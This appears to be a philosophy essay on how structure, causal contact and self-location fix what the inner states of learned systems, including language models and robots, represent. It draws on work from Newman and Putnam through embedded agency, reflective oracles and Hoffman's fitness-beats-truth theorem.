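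In general, let π be a permutation, a one-to-one reshuffling of everything there is. If a name referred to a, let it now refer to π(a). If a predicate applied to the members of a set F, let it now apply to the members of π(F), the set that results from reshuffling F. Since a is in F exactly when π(a) is in π(F), every simple sentence keeps its truth value. The same holds for relations between several things, and for longer sentences built with words such as "not" and "every". Even a complete list of true sentences therefore does not settle what any of the names refers to. Newman showed that a structure fits almost any collection of things, and Putnam showed that it also fits the actual world in a vast number of ways. Even if a language model produced only true sentences, their truth would not settle what its words refer to.

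### Observers in a world of pure structure

Stoica (2025), in *What makes you an observer?*, takes this kind of argument further by supposing that structure is all there is to physical reality. Quantum mechanics describes the state of the universe by a vector, and its change over time by an operator called the Hamiltonian, Ĥ. Other operators stand for physical properties, such as the position x̂ of a particle. Let S be a unitary operator, one that rotates vectors without changing their lengths, and suppose that it commutes with Ĥ, so that SĤ = ĤS. Then the operator

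x̂′ = S x̂ S†,

where S† undoes S, has exactly the same structural relation to Ĥ as x̂ does. There are infinitely many such S, and the world looks very different depending on which operators one takes to be the positions. Nothing in the structure singles out the right ones.

Suppose that a woman believes there is a red apple on her kitchen table. Stoica argues that the pattern in her brain also exists relative to other choices of operators, and that relative to most of them the apple is another colour or is not there. If structure were everything, each of these patterns would be as much an observer as she is, and her belief would give her no information about the kitchen. Since people plainly do know such things, Stoica concludes that reality includes something beyond structure, an intrinsic nature of the things that stand in relations. He thinks this intrinsic nature also makes some of the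 patterns conscious but not others. He also thinks that appealing to natural selection would not help, because a purely structural history of selection would have the same unwanted alternatives.

Besides the existence of these patterns, the argument also assumes that the woman treats each of them as equally likely to be her, much like the principle of indifference in the Boltzmann brain problem. She could reject that assumption. Stoica's conclusion about consciousness is a further step. If some operators really are positions and the rest are mathematical constructions out of them, the alternative patterns are not observers, just as Newman's list of pairs is not a genuine relation among a teapot, a sock and a spoon. This distinction requires a fact beyond pure structure, as Stoica says, but a naturalist can accept such a fact, because naturalism about minds does not imply that the physical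 world is nothing but structure.

### Which correspondences count

The most direct way to block Newman's construction is to exclude artificial relations. Being north of something is a real relation, whereas H in the teapot example is only a list of pairs. Carnap proposed something similar when he called genuine relations "founded", although he could not define the word in his own system. This restriction rules out the invented quantity that made the faulty map correct. But four craters on the Moon with the right spacing would match the network's states as well as the four cities do, and distance between craters is as natural as distance between cities. Distances also cannot distinguish a map from its mirror image. In other cases the restriction is too strict, because the robot's map might mark the gaps that are wide enough for the robot, a category that physicists would not call natural.

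Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that language models escape Newman's objection. One of his reasons is that the measure of similarity between a model's inner states is fixed, so a researcher cannot choose it to suit the result. This does not answer the objection, because the inner relation V was also fixed in Newman's construction, and only H could be chosen freely. Another reason is that his definition of a "world model" requires that people can interpret its relations. This makes the model's content depend on people who can already think about the world, and their ability to do so is part of what the theory was meant to explain.

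Shea's requirement of use is a better test. Neither the list of pairs involving the teapot nor the craters have any bearing on whether the network answers questions about cities correctly. In Williams's example, distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its states, the asteroids do not help explain how the frog catches flies. Gaps that fit the robot pass the test because they matter to the robot.

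Because the theory requires the system to use the correspondence, it needs an account of success, which Shea bases on functions that come from selection or learning. Shea also requires that the correspondence explain success directly, and not merely because it accompanies another correspondence that explains it. According to Søgaard, Frances Egan objects that choosing the most direct explanation depends partly on simplicity, and so on what suits the theorist. That is a problem when two correspondences always occur together. When they can vary separately, an experimenter can change one without changing the other and see which affects success.

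*Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension* gives a different answer to Newman. Newman assumed that a scientist's knowledge has the form "there is some relation with this structure", a trivial claim. But scientists can pick out a particular relation by working with it, and then find out what structure it has. Similarly, people can settle which way round to hold a map by walking about with it, without having to describe what they are doing. Carnap could not give this answer because he wanted science to identify things by description alone. He suggested identifying every station on the Eurasian railway network by its connections and other describable features. If two stations still matched in every respect, he held, there would be no objective difference between them, even though a traveller could be standing in one and not the other.

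Once a network's contact with the world has fixed what some of its states refer to, structure can fix what others refer to. Suppose contact ties three states to Paris, London and Berlin, and ties distance between states to distance on the ground. A fourth state lies 10.6 units from the state for Paris and 12.7 from the state for London. Madrid and a spot near Vienna both fit these figures, because Vienna is almost as far as Madrid from both Paris and London. The fourth state's distance from the state for Berlin distinguishes them, since Madrid is 1,870 kilometres from Berlin and Vienna only about 520. The network can thus represent the location of a city it has had no contact with.

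Putnam anticipated the appeal to contact, objecting that a theory about contact is just more sentences and that one can reinterpret the word "contact" like any other. The usual reply is that contact itself fixes what a state refers to, whatever the word "contact" refers to. The robot's wheels and sensors connect its map to the flat, even though the robot has no theory of how. This reply seems right, but it means that the structural view needs a causal or functional theory to supplement it and cannot replace one.

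### Networks trained on text

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offer another version of Harnad's worry about learning from a dictionary alone. They imagine an octopus that intercepts messages between two islanders and learns to imitate them. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, although it has never come across a coconut.

The city example suggests a solution, because structure can supply content where contact is missing. Researchers have found many correspondences between the inner states of language models and the world. Williams cites a study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who compared text-trained models' activations for colour words with how people perceive the colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

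A match of this kind has at least two explanations. The model may be using a correspondence with the colours or with the statistics of colour words. People write about turquoise and navy in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model that captured only the statistics of the words would match the colours as a side effect. Williams therefore applies Shea's conditions, which require that processing in the model be sensitive to relations among its states and that a better match with the world contribute to the model's success.

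There is some evidence for the first condition. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that certain models answer questions about capital cities by adding a particular vector to an inner state. While a model was processing "China", adding the vector that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" tended to move the answer towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often raised the ranking of the right city without making it the answer. Mallory suggests that attention heads could make such relations usable by a language model. An attention head compares the vectors for different words by computing a dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. He contrasts this with an older kind of network that compresses its input into a single vector and has no operation for comparing one word's vector with another's.

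The second condition is harder to test, because success could mean either stating facts or predicting text. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard the news. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams holds that the model's training determines which kind of success counts, and thinks human feedback can make answering truthfully the task. But a model might use real geography even to predict text. For example, it could imitate a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the real capitals and then introducing mistakes.

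Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations. Facts and word statistics sometimes diverge. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. A researcher could adjust a model's inner states to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. In a similar experiment, Yida Chen and colleagues pushed two models' activations for city names away from the values that fitted the cities' real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. But the researchers did not make the corresponding change for word statistics, and they scored the models on factual accuracy, although both had been trained only to predict text. Their result shows that the activations affect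 the answers, but not whether they do so because they match the cities' real locations or because they match how people write about places.

Søgaard is more confident. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he argues that models too small to memorise their training text need a world model to predict it. He cites researchers who aligned the word vectors of two languages without any translations and extracted a bilingual dictionary, as evidence that a world model can support reference. He calls this weak reference (to another representation of the world), as opposed to strong reference (to the world itself). The distinction matters because speakers of English and German write about the same things, so their word statistics should have similar shapes. Researchers could then align the vectors even if the vectors tracked only the words.

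Søgaard has a better argument that inner structure must play some part. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", the first because it associates doors with slamming and the second because it associates them with Benny. If we considered only the history of the words, we would have no reason to say that the first model understands the sentence better. Søgaard concludes that reference depends on both inner structure and the history of the words. Inner structure is the more natural explanation for colour words, while chains of use going back to the thing named are more natural for proper names.

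### What compression loses

Training packs a huge amount of text into a limited number of weights. Kelly argues in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* that this process keeps patterns that recur across many texts but loses the links between particular claims and the evidence for them. A model can learn when scholars write phrases like "Smith (2019) shows that". Learning this pattern does not preserve the connection between the name and what Smith's paper contains, because that connection is a fact about a single text. A larger model will write more convincing citations, but on Kelly's account they are still continuations that suit the context. Letting the model look up documents can restore the connection, but only by adding a separate mechanism.

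The claim that training cannot preserve such links is too strong if it means that a model never learns what a given paper says. If thousands of authors describe a famous paper's result, the pairing of its name with its result is a recurring pattern. Kelly would answer that the model still did not get the claim from the paper itself. This is true, but most people who know that Paris is the capital of France have also forgotten where they learned it, and their belief is still about Paris. Kelly accepts that a model's inner states may be about things in the world even if its outputs have lost their connection with evidence. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, he argues that models compress the conceptual and relational structure that language expresses, not just sequences of words.

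The objection therefore concerns the grounds for a claim more than its content. It does affect the structural view in one way, because that view needs some states to be linked to particular things. Paris appears in so many texts that a model can easily distinguish its name from others and relate it to them correctly. A village that one traveller mentioned once may leave no trace in the model, or may blend with similar villages, and then no state is about that village in particular.

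### Scoring shared structure

| Requirement | Structure alone | Structure that a system uses, with some contact |
|---|---|---|
| Content is physical | Yes, but almost any content fits | Yes, given a physical account of use and contact |
| Content can be wrong | Only about how many things there are | Yes, and by degrees |
| Content is relevant to behaviour | No, most correspondences have no effect | Yes, a closer match can explain greater success |
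| The process that produced content ties it to truth | No | For relations that affect success |
| The account's believers have content | Not explained | Yes, including some abstract thought |

Shared structure helps explain the abstract thoughts that theories of function had difficulty explaining. Someone who has lived through many days can represent tomorrow as the day related to today as today is to yesterday. Physicists can likewise think about quarks through the relations quarks have to particles that leave traces in detectors. An engineer's concept of content might work the same way, through its relations to things she has encountered, such as maps, mistakes and successful journeys.

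The chair legs on the robot's map are a harder case, because a mismatch with their real widths improves the score. If the robot uses the exaggerated widths only to decide how far to keep away, one could say that the map represents safe distances and gets them right. But if it also uses them to judge whether it can pass between two legs, it will turn back from gaps it could have driven through. The same widths cannot be right for both purposes, and the legs' real widths explain the mistake.

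## How a system can include itself in its picture of the world

To use a map of a flat, a robot has to identify which point on the map is its own position. No amount of accurate detail in the map supplies this. Even if the map shows a small round machine beside the sofa, the robot cannot use it to steer until something in its circuits treats that machine's position as the robot's own starting point.

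The philosopher John Perry made the same point about people with the story of Rudolph Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the library at Stanford. *So You Think You Exist?* (Ismael and Pollock, 2006) has Lingens find a complete biography of himself. He reads that its subject once woke in that library with no memory, and he pities the man. He could not learn that he is the man in the book from any further third-person facts about Rudolph Lingens. He is missing the kind of information that a red dot adds to a street map by marking the reader's location.

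The dot picks out a place in the town simply by being there. Ismael and Pollock think "I", "here" and "now" work the same way, and call them reflexive designators. These terms do not depend on a description, so they keep their reference however mistaken the speaker is. If Lingens woke up believing about himself everything that Elvis Presley believed about himself, his "I" would still refer to Lingens.

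### How "here" gets its reference

Ismael and Pollock ask what a designer would have to build into a machine. A chess program does not need "here", because it deals with only one board. A system that watches a room through cameras in the corners of the ceiling does not need it either, since it can give every object a position in the room. It can also identify which of the mechanical hands on the floor are its own by learning which ones it controls.

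A machine that carries its sensors around gets its data as distances and directions from wherever it is. If it has to work in unpredictable places, it needs "here" as a basic part of its design. Suppose its designer instead supplied a description of the machine's body, and the machine located everything relative to whatever fitted that description. If it later discovered that nothing fitted, all its beliefs about its surroundings would lose their support.

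Suppose the cleaning robot's range sensor registers a wall 1.2 metres ahead. The reading concerns the robot's own location because the sensor is there, and so are the wheels turned by the motor commands that depend on the reading. The network therefore does not have to represent what the wall is ahead of. Once the kidnapped robot's owner has carried it to the bedroom, its sensors and wheels are there, so its "here" refers to the bedroom. Its map of the flat may also be accurate. The mistake is in the marker, which matches "here" with the kitchen.

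A state that works as "me" needs a similar connection with action. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was in his own trolley. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis replace him with an imagined robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. Its memory contains the sentence "I am leaking oil", and its rule for leaking robots is to find them, grab them and tow them to the repair shop. JP-B4 then searches for a robot called "I" and reports that it cannot find one. A different program could make the robot drive to the shop whenever the name "JP-B4" appears in the rule. For that robot, "JP-B4" would affect action in the way that "I" does for Perry.

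On their account, a token is a self-representation if the system uses it to represent something, the thing it represents is that system, and any action the system directs at the token's object affects the system itself. Wiring can connect the token to the right information. A sensor in JP-B4's elbow measures only that elbow, so JP-B4 never has to infer whose elbow it is. The sensor may still report the wrong angle, and JP-B4 could also be wrong about whose elbow it was if a technician crossed the sensor's wires with another robot's.

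Ismael and Pollock argue, more radically, that "I" cannot refer to a body or any part of one, and that reasoning with "I" works equally well if it refers to nothing. The pointer on a satellite navigation device could stand for the pointer itself, the device or the device's location, and nothing about its use decides between them. On their view, a robot built to think like a person would falsely believe "I exist", and they see no clear reason to think people are different. But JP-B4's token sends one particular machine to the repair shop, and the trip succeeds because that machine is the one that leaks. There may be no exact answer about whether the token covers the robot's detachable battery, but that would only make its reference vague.

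### Taylor's claim that all reference starts from a standpoint

Jessica Taylor argued that physicalists must account for the observers who have evidence for physics. She compares the word "I" to a computer's local address. Every computer can use the address 127.0.0.1 for itself, even without an internet connection, so which machine the address refers to depends on which machine is using it.

Telling N places apart takes about log₂N bits, so an address that is unique across a territory has to get longer as the territory grows. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 squares of floor in one flat, but numbering the squares in a million such flats takes 30. A robot that needs to refer only to the square beneath it can use the same short code wherever it is.

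Taylor's larger claim is that all reference ultimately works like this. Even replacing "the dog over there" with "the dog at" a certain latitude and longitude may not single out one dog, because a large enough universe could contain a twin Earth with a dog at the same coordinates. People succeed in talking about this dog without adding enough detail to rule out every twin. Their success therefore can't depend on a uniquely fitting description, and depends instead on light that travels from the dog to the speaker and on what the speaker can do to the dog.

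She applies the same reasoning to "the physical world". People who define the phrase as whatever causes the results of experiments mean experiments whose results reach them, which excludes experiments on a twin Earth. Physical vocabulary also could not have originally given the word "water" its reference, because people drank and talked about water long before anyone knew its chemical formula. Taylor says these are puzzles for physicalists and does not claim they refute physicalism.

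Newman's objection showed that a description of structure fits almost anything unless some contact with the world narrows it down, and any such contact happens at a particular place and time. The claim about reference is therefore plausible. Readers of Taylor's post mostly objected to what she seemed to infer from it. One commenter said she had shown that standpoints are fundamental to meaning, but she had then treated them as fundamental to what exists. Chris Leong agreed that people can pick things out only relative to themselves, but thought they could still posit an objective world behind what they observe.

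Taylor replied that it is absurd to say there may be things nobody can refer to, because the phrase "things nobody can refer to" refers to them. Her critics answered that one can refer to a class without being able to single out its members. Some gave the example of the real numbers, which outnumber all possible finite names. Taylor pointed out that "the objective world" is meant to name one thing, not a class.

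Even if she is right about that phrase, the reply concerns only what people can coherently say. A walker who speaks of "the valley behind that ridge" identifies the valley by its position relative to their own. But the valley was there before the walker arrived, and it can be fully described without mentioning them.

Another commenter imagined intelligent creatures evolving in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The creatures refer to things around them, and some develop theories that treat standpoints as a basic part of reality. Someone watching from outside could explain all of this, including the theories, from the rules of the grid. The commenter asked why people should think they are different.

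Taylor answered that the watcher begins with only a pattern of squares. To find creatures or acts of reference in it, she has to apply concepts she learned by referring to things herself. The creatures could also treat their own position as special and hers as remote. Taylor added that a neutral account of both should treat neither as special. With that addition, a naturalist can accept most of Taylor's view. People have to start from where they are, but their final picture can describe that starting point as one place among many. The picture still has to include a way to find that place again.

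### Linking data to a world that contains the system

Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes this link as something a system has to learn. His example is Cai, an imaginary program that receives only colours, four at a time. Cai provisionally assumes that it is the black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and that each colour comes from one of the four tiles next to it. These tiles can be black, white or grey, while the colours Cai receives are cyan, yellow and magenta.

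On one hypothesis, Cai always sees black tiles as cyan, white tiles as yellow and grey tiles as magenta, but the tiles change according to complicated laws with several exceptions. On a rival hypothesis, the laws are simple: neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else happens. Cai's perception is more complicated, however, because a grey tile to the north looks the same as a black one. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours in future.

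Bensinger uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for the part of a hypothesis that connects data with the world. Cai cannot judge its physics separately from its bridge. With no limit on how complicated a bridge could be, the whole universe might be a single apricot, with a special rule connecting each of its atoms to some experience. If bridges had to be extremely simple, Cai would conclude that the world is made of things shaped like its own experiences. The cleaning robot faces a smaller version of this problem when its readings get shorter in the hall, because either the hall is narrow or there is dust on the sensor.

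Building in a fixed bridge might not avoid the problem, because programmers are not certain how a machine's data arise from physics, and its hardware may change. Bensinger also notes that Cai's picture of itself must be wrong, since a single tile is too simple to carry out Cai's computations.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel tried to replace such special-purpose bridges with one general rule. In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains a problem with programs that describe the world only in terms of their own inputs and outputs. Suppose someone throws a towel over such a program's camera, so that every pixel turns black. For the program, a theory in which physics changes whenever all the pixels are black is only slightly more complicated than one in which physics stays the same, because "all pixels black" is a simple event in its data. The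 same event is very complicated to describe in terms of physics, because the description has to include that particular camera and towel.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel have a program consider hypotheses that describe the universe from no particular point of view. The program searches for itself in each hypothesis by looking for places where the universe runs the program's own code. To decide whether a physical universe runs a given computation, Kosoy and Appel use a counterfactual test. The universe runs a program on some input if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

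Suppose a robot is checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares a case in which its code responds to a red room by raising the left arm with a case in which its code raises the right arm instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, then somewhere the robot's code is receiving a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see one. If the world is the same in both cases, the hypothesis does not predict it. If the possibilities partly overlap, the amount of overlap gives a probability.

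The formal version uses a set Φ of possible physical histories and a set Γ, each member of which gives a possible answer to every computation under consideration. A hypothesis covers both together, so it can link a number on a calculator's screen to the answer to 7 × 9. An operation called the bridge transform then adds a subset α of Γ, containing the members that the physical facts don't rule out. If someone has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, every member of α gives 63, and the universe counts as having run that computation. If nothing in the universe depends on 7 × 9, α also includes members that give other answers, such as 16 or 42.

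"Infra-Bayesian" refers to the use of sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. This lets the program leave the output of a computation undetermined, which it must do to work out how the world would differ if the output were different.

Under this test, the number of copies of a program does not matter. Kosoy compares two servers in different rooms with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, and sees no clear point at which two copies become one. In her theory, a program either receives a certain input somewhere or does not, possibly with some probability.

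This improves on a separate bridge for each system because the same physical test applies to every program. It also rules out many of the arbitrary matches that were a problem for the structural view, since a pattern of craters would not differ if the robot's code had a different output. But a system can run a program without having a map, so the theory still needs an account of what the program's states are about. The theory is also at an early stage. Kosoy and Appel had worked out the basic mathematics but had not proved that their agents learn faster. Their transform always left open the possibility that every computation is running, but *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this limitation with a new version of the transform.

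### A program that contains its own description

Kosoy and Appel's agent has to know its own code. The mathematician Stephen Kleene showed how a program can describe its own code completely without an infinite regress, in which the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, however, gives this regress as a reason why no agent can explicitly represent itself in full.

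Take any program text s that has a blank in it, and let d(s) be the text that results from filling the blank with a quotation of s. Now let t be the text "Work out d(__), then do J with the result", where J can be any task. Filling the blank in t with t itself gives the program d(t), which amounts to:

Work out d(t), then do J with the result.

When this program runs, it computes d(t), its own complete text. It can then print the text, count its letters or search a model of the universe for places where that text is running. The program contains a recipe shorter than the text it produces, rather than a copy of itself inside a copy of itself.

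Kleene's second recursion theorem states the general result that, for any computable function f that takes a program and an input, there is a program e whose output on every input x is f(e, x). In effect, a programmer can always give a program access to its own code. The same technique can give two programs access to each other's code.

### Why a memory cannot record its whole state

A program's code stays the same while it runs, but the contents of its memory change, and a memory cannot hold a complete record of its own contents along with anything else. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. To record both its own state and whether the kitchen door is open, it would need a different state for each of 2 × 2ⁿ combinations. With three bits, 16 combinations would have to share eight states, so at least two of them would be recorded identically.

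Adding memory doesn't help, because the new bits are also part of the state. If the robot stores a copy of its trained weights on a second chip, it has a complete record of the weights, but not of everything on both chips. The argument about an endless regress was right in this respect.

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or by chance. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes the classical result to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. The robot cannot tell two states of the flat apart if its own state is the same in both.

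An outside observer can partly make up for this. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* notes that a second observer could check whether the first had observed perfectly, but would then be unable to check itself. For example, the engineer can read every bit in the robot's memory, but not every detail of her own brain while she does so.

### A machine that does the opposite of what it predicts

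Prediction raises a different difficulty, unrelated to memory size. Suppose an engineer asks the robot whether it will turn left in one minute, and wires it to turn right if it answers yes and left if it answers no. Either answer will be wrong, because the wiring makes the robot do the opposite of what it predicts.

The engineer can work out from the wiring and the robot's present state which answer it will give, and write a correct prediction of the turn on paper. The robot can also report the turn correctly after making it. Ismael (2024) makes the same observation in *The Open Universe* about a computer that has to say whether the next word on its screen will be "no". Another computer could answer truthfully, and so could the same computer at another time. The problem arises because giving the answer changes the fact it describes.

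Ismael calls this interference, and it can also make predictions come true. An influential analyst's favourable forecast can push up a share price. If the engineer reversed the robot's wiring so that it always turned the way it had predicted, either prediction would be correct. But it would be correct because it caused the turn, not because the robot had detected a fact that was already settled. A self-representation can therefore be accurate without being evidence of anything except the system's own decision.

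*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends the argument to every physical device that observes, predicts or remembers. Let u be a complete history of the universe. The device's answer to a question is Y(u), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity Γ(u) if, for each possible value K, someone can set it up in a way that guarantees it correctly answers "Does Γ equal K?"

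Now let Γ be the opposite of the device's answer, so that Γ(u) = −Y(u), and suppose the question is whether Γ equals 1. The correct answer is 1 when Γ is 1 and −1 when Γ is −1, so it always equals Γ. To be correct, the device would need Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y can only be 1 or −1. Every device therefore has at least one quantity it cannot infer.

The proof does not use any law of physics. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert adds that such limits would hold even for devices that could out-compute any ordinary computer or send signals faster than light. In his view, these limits show that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error. The sense is limited because the proof relies on a question about the device's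 own answer, and for most questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, the device's answer has no relevant effect on the outcome.

### How randomness avoids the contradiction

The equation p = 1 − p has the solution p = ½, which is neither a yes nor a no. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this solution. It starts from a problem in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, then whatever they choose, the loser should have chosen differently. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither ever finishes.

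In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. Alan Turing's oracles can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that consult the same oracle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the resulting hierarchy, in which each type of machine can answer questions about the types below it but not about its own type.

A reflective oracle does answer questions about machines that consult it. Given a machine M and a probability p, it answers whether M's chance of returning 1 is greater than p, according to these rules:

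- If the chance is greater than p, it always answers 1.
- If the chance is less than p, it always answers 0.
- If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Let M be a machine that queries the oracle about itself with p = ½ and then returns the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, so q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1, also a contradiction. So q must be ½, which satisfies the rules. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies them for all such machines at once.

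In matching pennies, players that consult a reflective oracle each choose heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium: neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Each player can model the other as an ordinary part of the world, without special treatment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses reflective oracles to let players reason about each other without an infinite regress.

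Switching to probabilities is not enough by itself. Suppose the robot announces its exact chance of turning left, and the engineer has wired it to turn left if the announced figure is below ½ and right otherwise. Any figure below ½ makes a left turn certain, and any other figure rules it out, so every figure is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by giving only yes-or-no answers about the probability, never the exact figure. Its answer may be random when the probability equals the threshold it is asked about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a machine can narrow down a probability by asking about one value after another, but reaches the correct one only in the limit.

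Reflective oracles are idealisations that no real robot can use, but they show that a system can hold accurate beliefs about itself, and about others reasoning about it, without contradiction. These beliefs are weaker than the predictions that the opposing machine rules out. For example, a machine can know that it is equally likely to return 0 or 1 without knowing which it will return this time.

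### Which self-representations remain possible

The self-representations the robot needs are far from these limits. To store its position to the nearest centimetre in a flat measuring ten metres by eight, it has to distinguish 800,000 squares, which takes 20 bits. A low-battery warning takes one bit, and it can be accurate without distinguishing between the billions of circuit states that can occur when the battery is low. The robot can also hold a record of an earlier state and, if it has enough storage, a complete copy of its trained weights.

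A system can predict much of its own behaviour. If a robot always returns to its charger when its battery falls to 10%, it can predict the return correctly, because making the prediction doesn't affect the rule. Where a prediction does affect the behaviour, the robot can still be right if the effect makes the prediction true, or if it predicts only a probability. It cannot store a complete record of its present state and still have room for anything else. It also cannot give a correct yes-or-no prediction of an action if it always does the opposite of what it predicts.

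The engineer is in the same position when she applies a theory of content to herself. She can believe that learned systems can represent the world without having a record of every neuron in her brain, just as she can know that all hearts pump blood without having examined her own. Her belief applies to her brain because her brain is a learned system, and this includes the brain state that is the belief itself. Nothing in the mathematics prevents that belief from being true, but the mathematics does not guarantee that training will give a learned system an accurate picture of itself.

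## Whether training for success produces accurate representations

Evolution and gradient descent respond only to how well a system performs, without comparing its inner states with the things they represent. Plantinga concluded that a material creature has no reason to expect its beliefs to be true. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman reaches a similar conclusion about perception. He accepts that perceptions affect behaviour, but thinks that animals do best with perceptions that do not match the world.

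### Why fitness might beat truth

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored in different parts of the disk, and the computer would be harder to use if people had to deal with the files' actual locations. According to his interface theory of perception, the objects people see are like the folder, and perhaps space and time are too.

His main mathematical support is a theorem about animals choosing where to live. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a paper Hoffman co-wrote, suppose that each possible state of a territory, w, has a fitness value f(w), and that an animal looking at the territory has one of a limited number of sensory states. Two kinds of animal have the same senses. Both use Bayes' theorem to work out P(w|x), the probability of each state of the territory given the sensory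 state x, but they use the result differently:

- A *Truth* animal finds the most probable state of each territory, and chooses the territory where that state has the highest value.
- A *Fitness-only* animal works out the average value to expect, F(x) = Σ f(w)P(w|x), and chooses the territory where this is highest.

The strategies can lead to different choices when an intermediate amount of something is best. An animal can die of thirst with too little water, for example, or drown in too much. The following table gives invented figures for an animal that can see only whether the ground is dark or pale.

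| Water in the territory | Value to the animal | Chance if the ground is dark | Chance if the ground is pale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| A little | 6 | 0% | 60% |
| The ideal amount | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| A flood | 0 | 30% | 0% |

The Truth animal's best guess is that dark ground has the ideal amount of water and pale ground has a little, so it chooses dark ground, which is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. The Fitness-only animal chooses pale ground, which is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. If more water were always better, so that a flood was worth 14, dark ground would be worth 8.2 on average and both animals would choose it. But Prakash and colleagues expect values that peak in the middle to be common, because animals have to keep their water, salt and oxygen within limits.

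A Fitness-only animal's first choice can never have a lower average value than a Truth animal's, because it chooses the highest average by definition. The theorem adds an estimate of how often it does strictly better. If |X| is the number of sensory states, then over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so drives it to extinction, is at least

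(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1).

This is one third for four sensory states and about 98% for 100.

The bound is less secure than the rest of the theorem. The proof counts the possible pairings of the territories that the two strategies rank highest, and it assumes that every pairing is equally likely. But both strategies use the same values and probabilities, so they should agree more often than this assumption implies. If each sensory state were compatible with only one amount of water, they would always agree, however many sensory states there were.

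A more serious problem is that the winning animal also relies on accurate information. Pale ground is the better choice only if the probabilities in the table are right, and an animal that wrongly assumed that pale ground was usually flooded would avoid it. The theorem shows that acting on a single best guess is worse than taking every possibility into account. Prakash and colleagues say they gave both animals the same Bayesian reasoning so that the strategies could compete, and that they doubt perception involves inferences about an objective world. Evolution could produce an animal that prefers pale ground and has no state that represents water, but that preference would serve the animal well only while its needs stayed the same.

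### One set of senses for many goals

Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* summarises a related objection that Barton Anderson raised in 2015. An animal that perceived only how good its water level was could tell that something was wrong, but not whether it needed more water or less. To correct the problem, it would have to track the amount of water.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, give the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. The frog could choose where to lay its eggs even if very fresh and very salty pools looked the same to it, since its eggs would hatch in neither. But if it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, it needs to tell those pools apart.

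Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evolution. Each world contained 11 amounts of a resource, and each animal saw every amount as either red or green. They called an animal's perception veridical if the red amounts were all smaller or all larger than the green ones. In each generation, 1,000 animals made 100 choices. The animals knew what each amount was currently worth and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff. Those with higher total payoffs tended to have more offspring, which inherited their colour scheme with occasional mutations.

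When the payoffs never changed, veridical perception was the most common kind after 1,500 generations in only 8% of simulations, much as Hoffman would predict. The figure rose to 12% with five sets of payoffs, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 sets, 82% of surviving animals divided the 11 amounts as evenly as possible, into five and six. Most of the animals with non-veridical perception had only one amount in the wrong colour, at one end of the scale.

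This accuracy is modest, because an animal with two colours can represent little more than whether there is a lot or a little. It probably also depended on the payoffs varying smoothly. Neighbouring amounts tended to have similar payoffs, so grouping them together was useful. If payoffs had varied randomly from one amount to the next, representing the real order of the amounts would not have helped.

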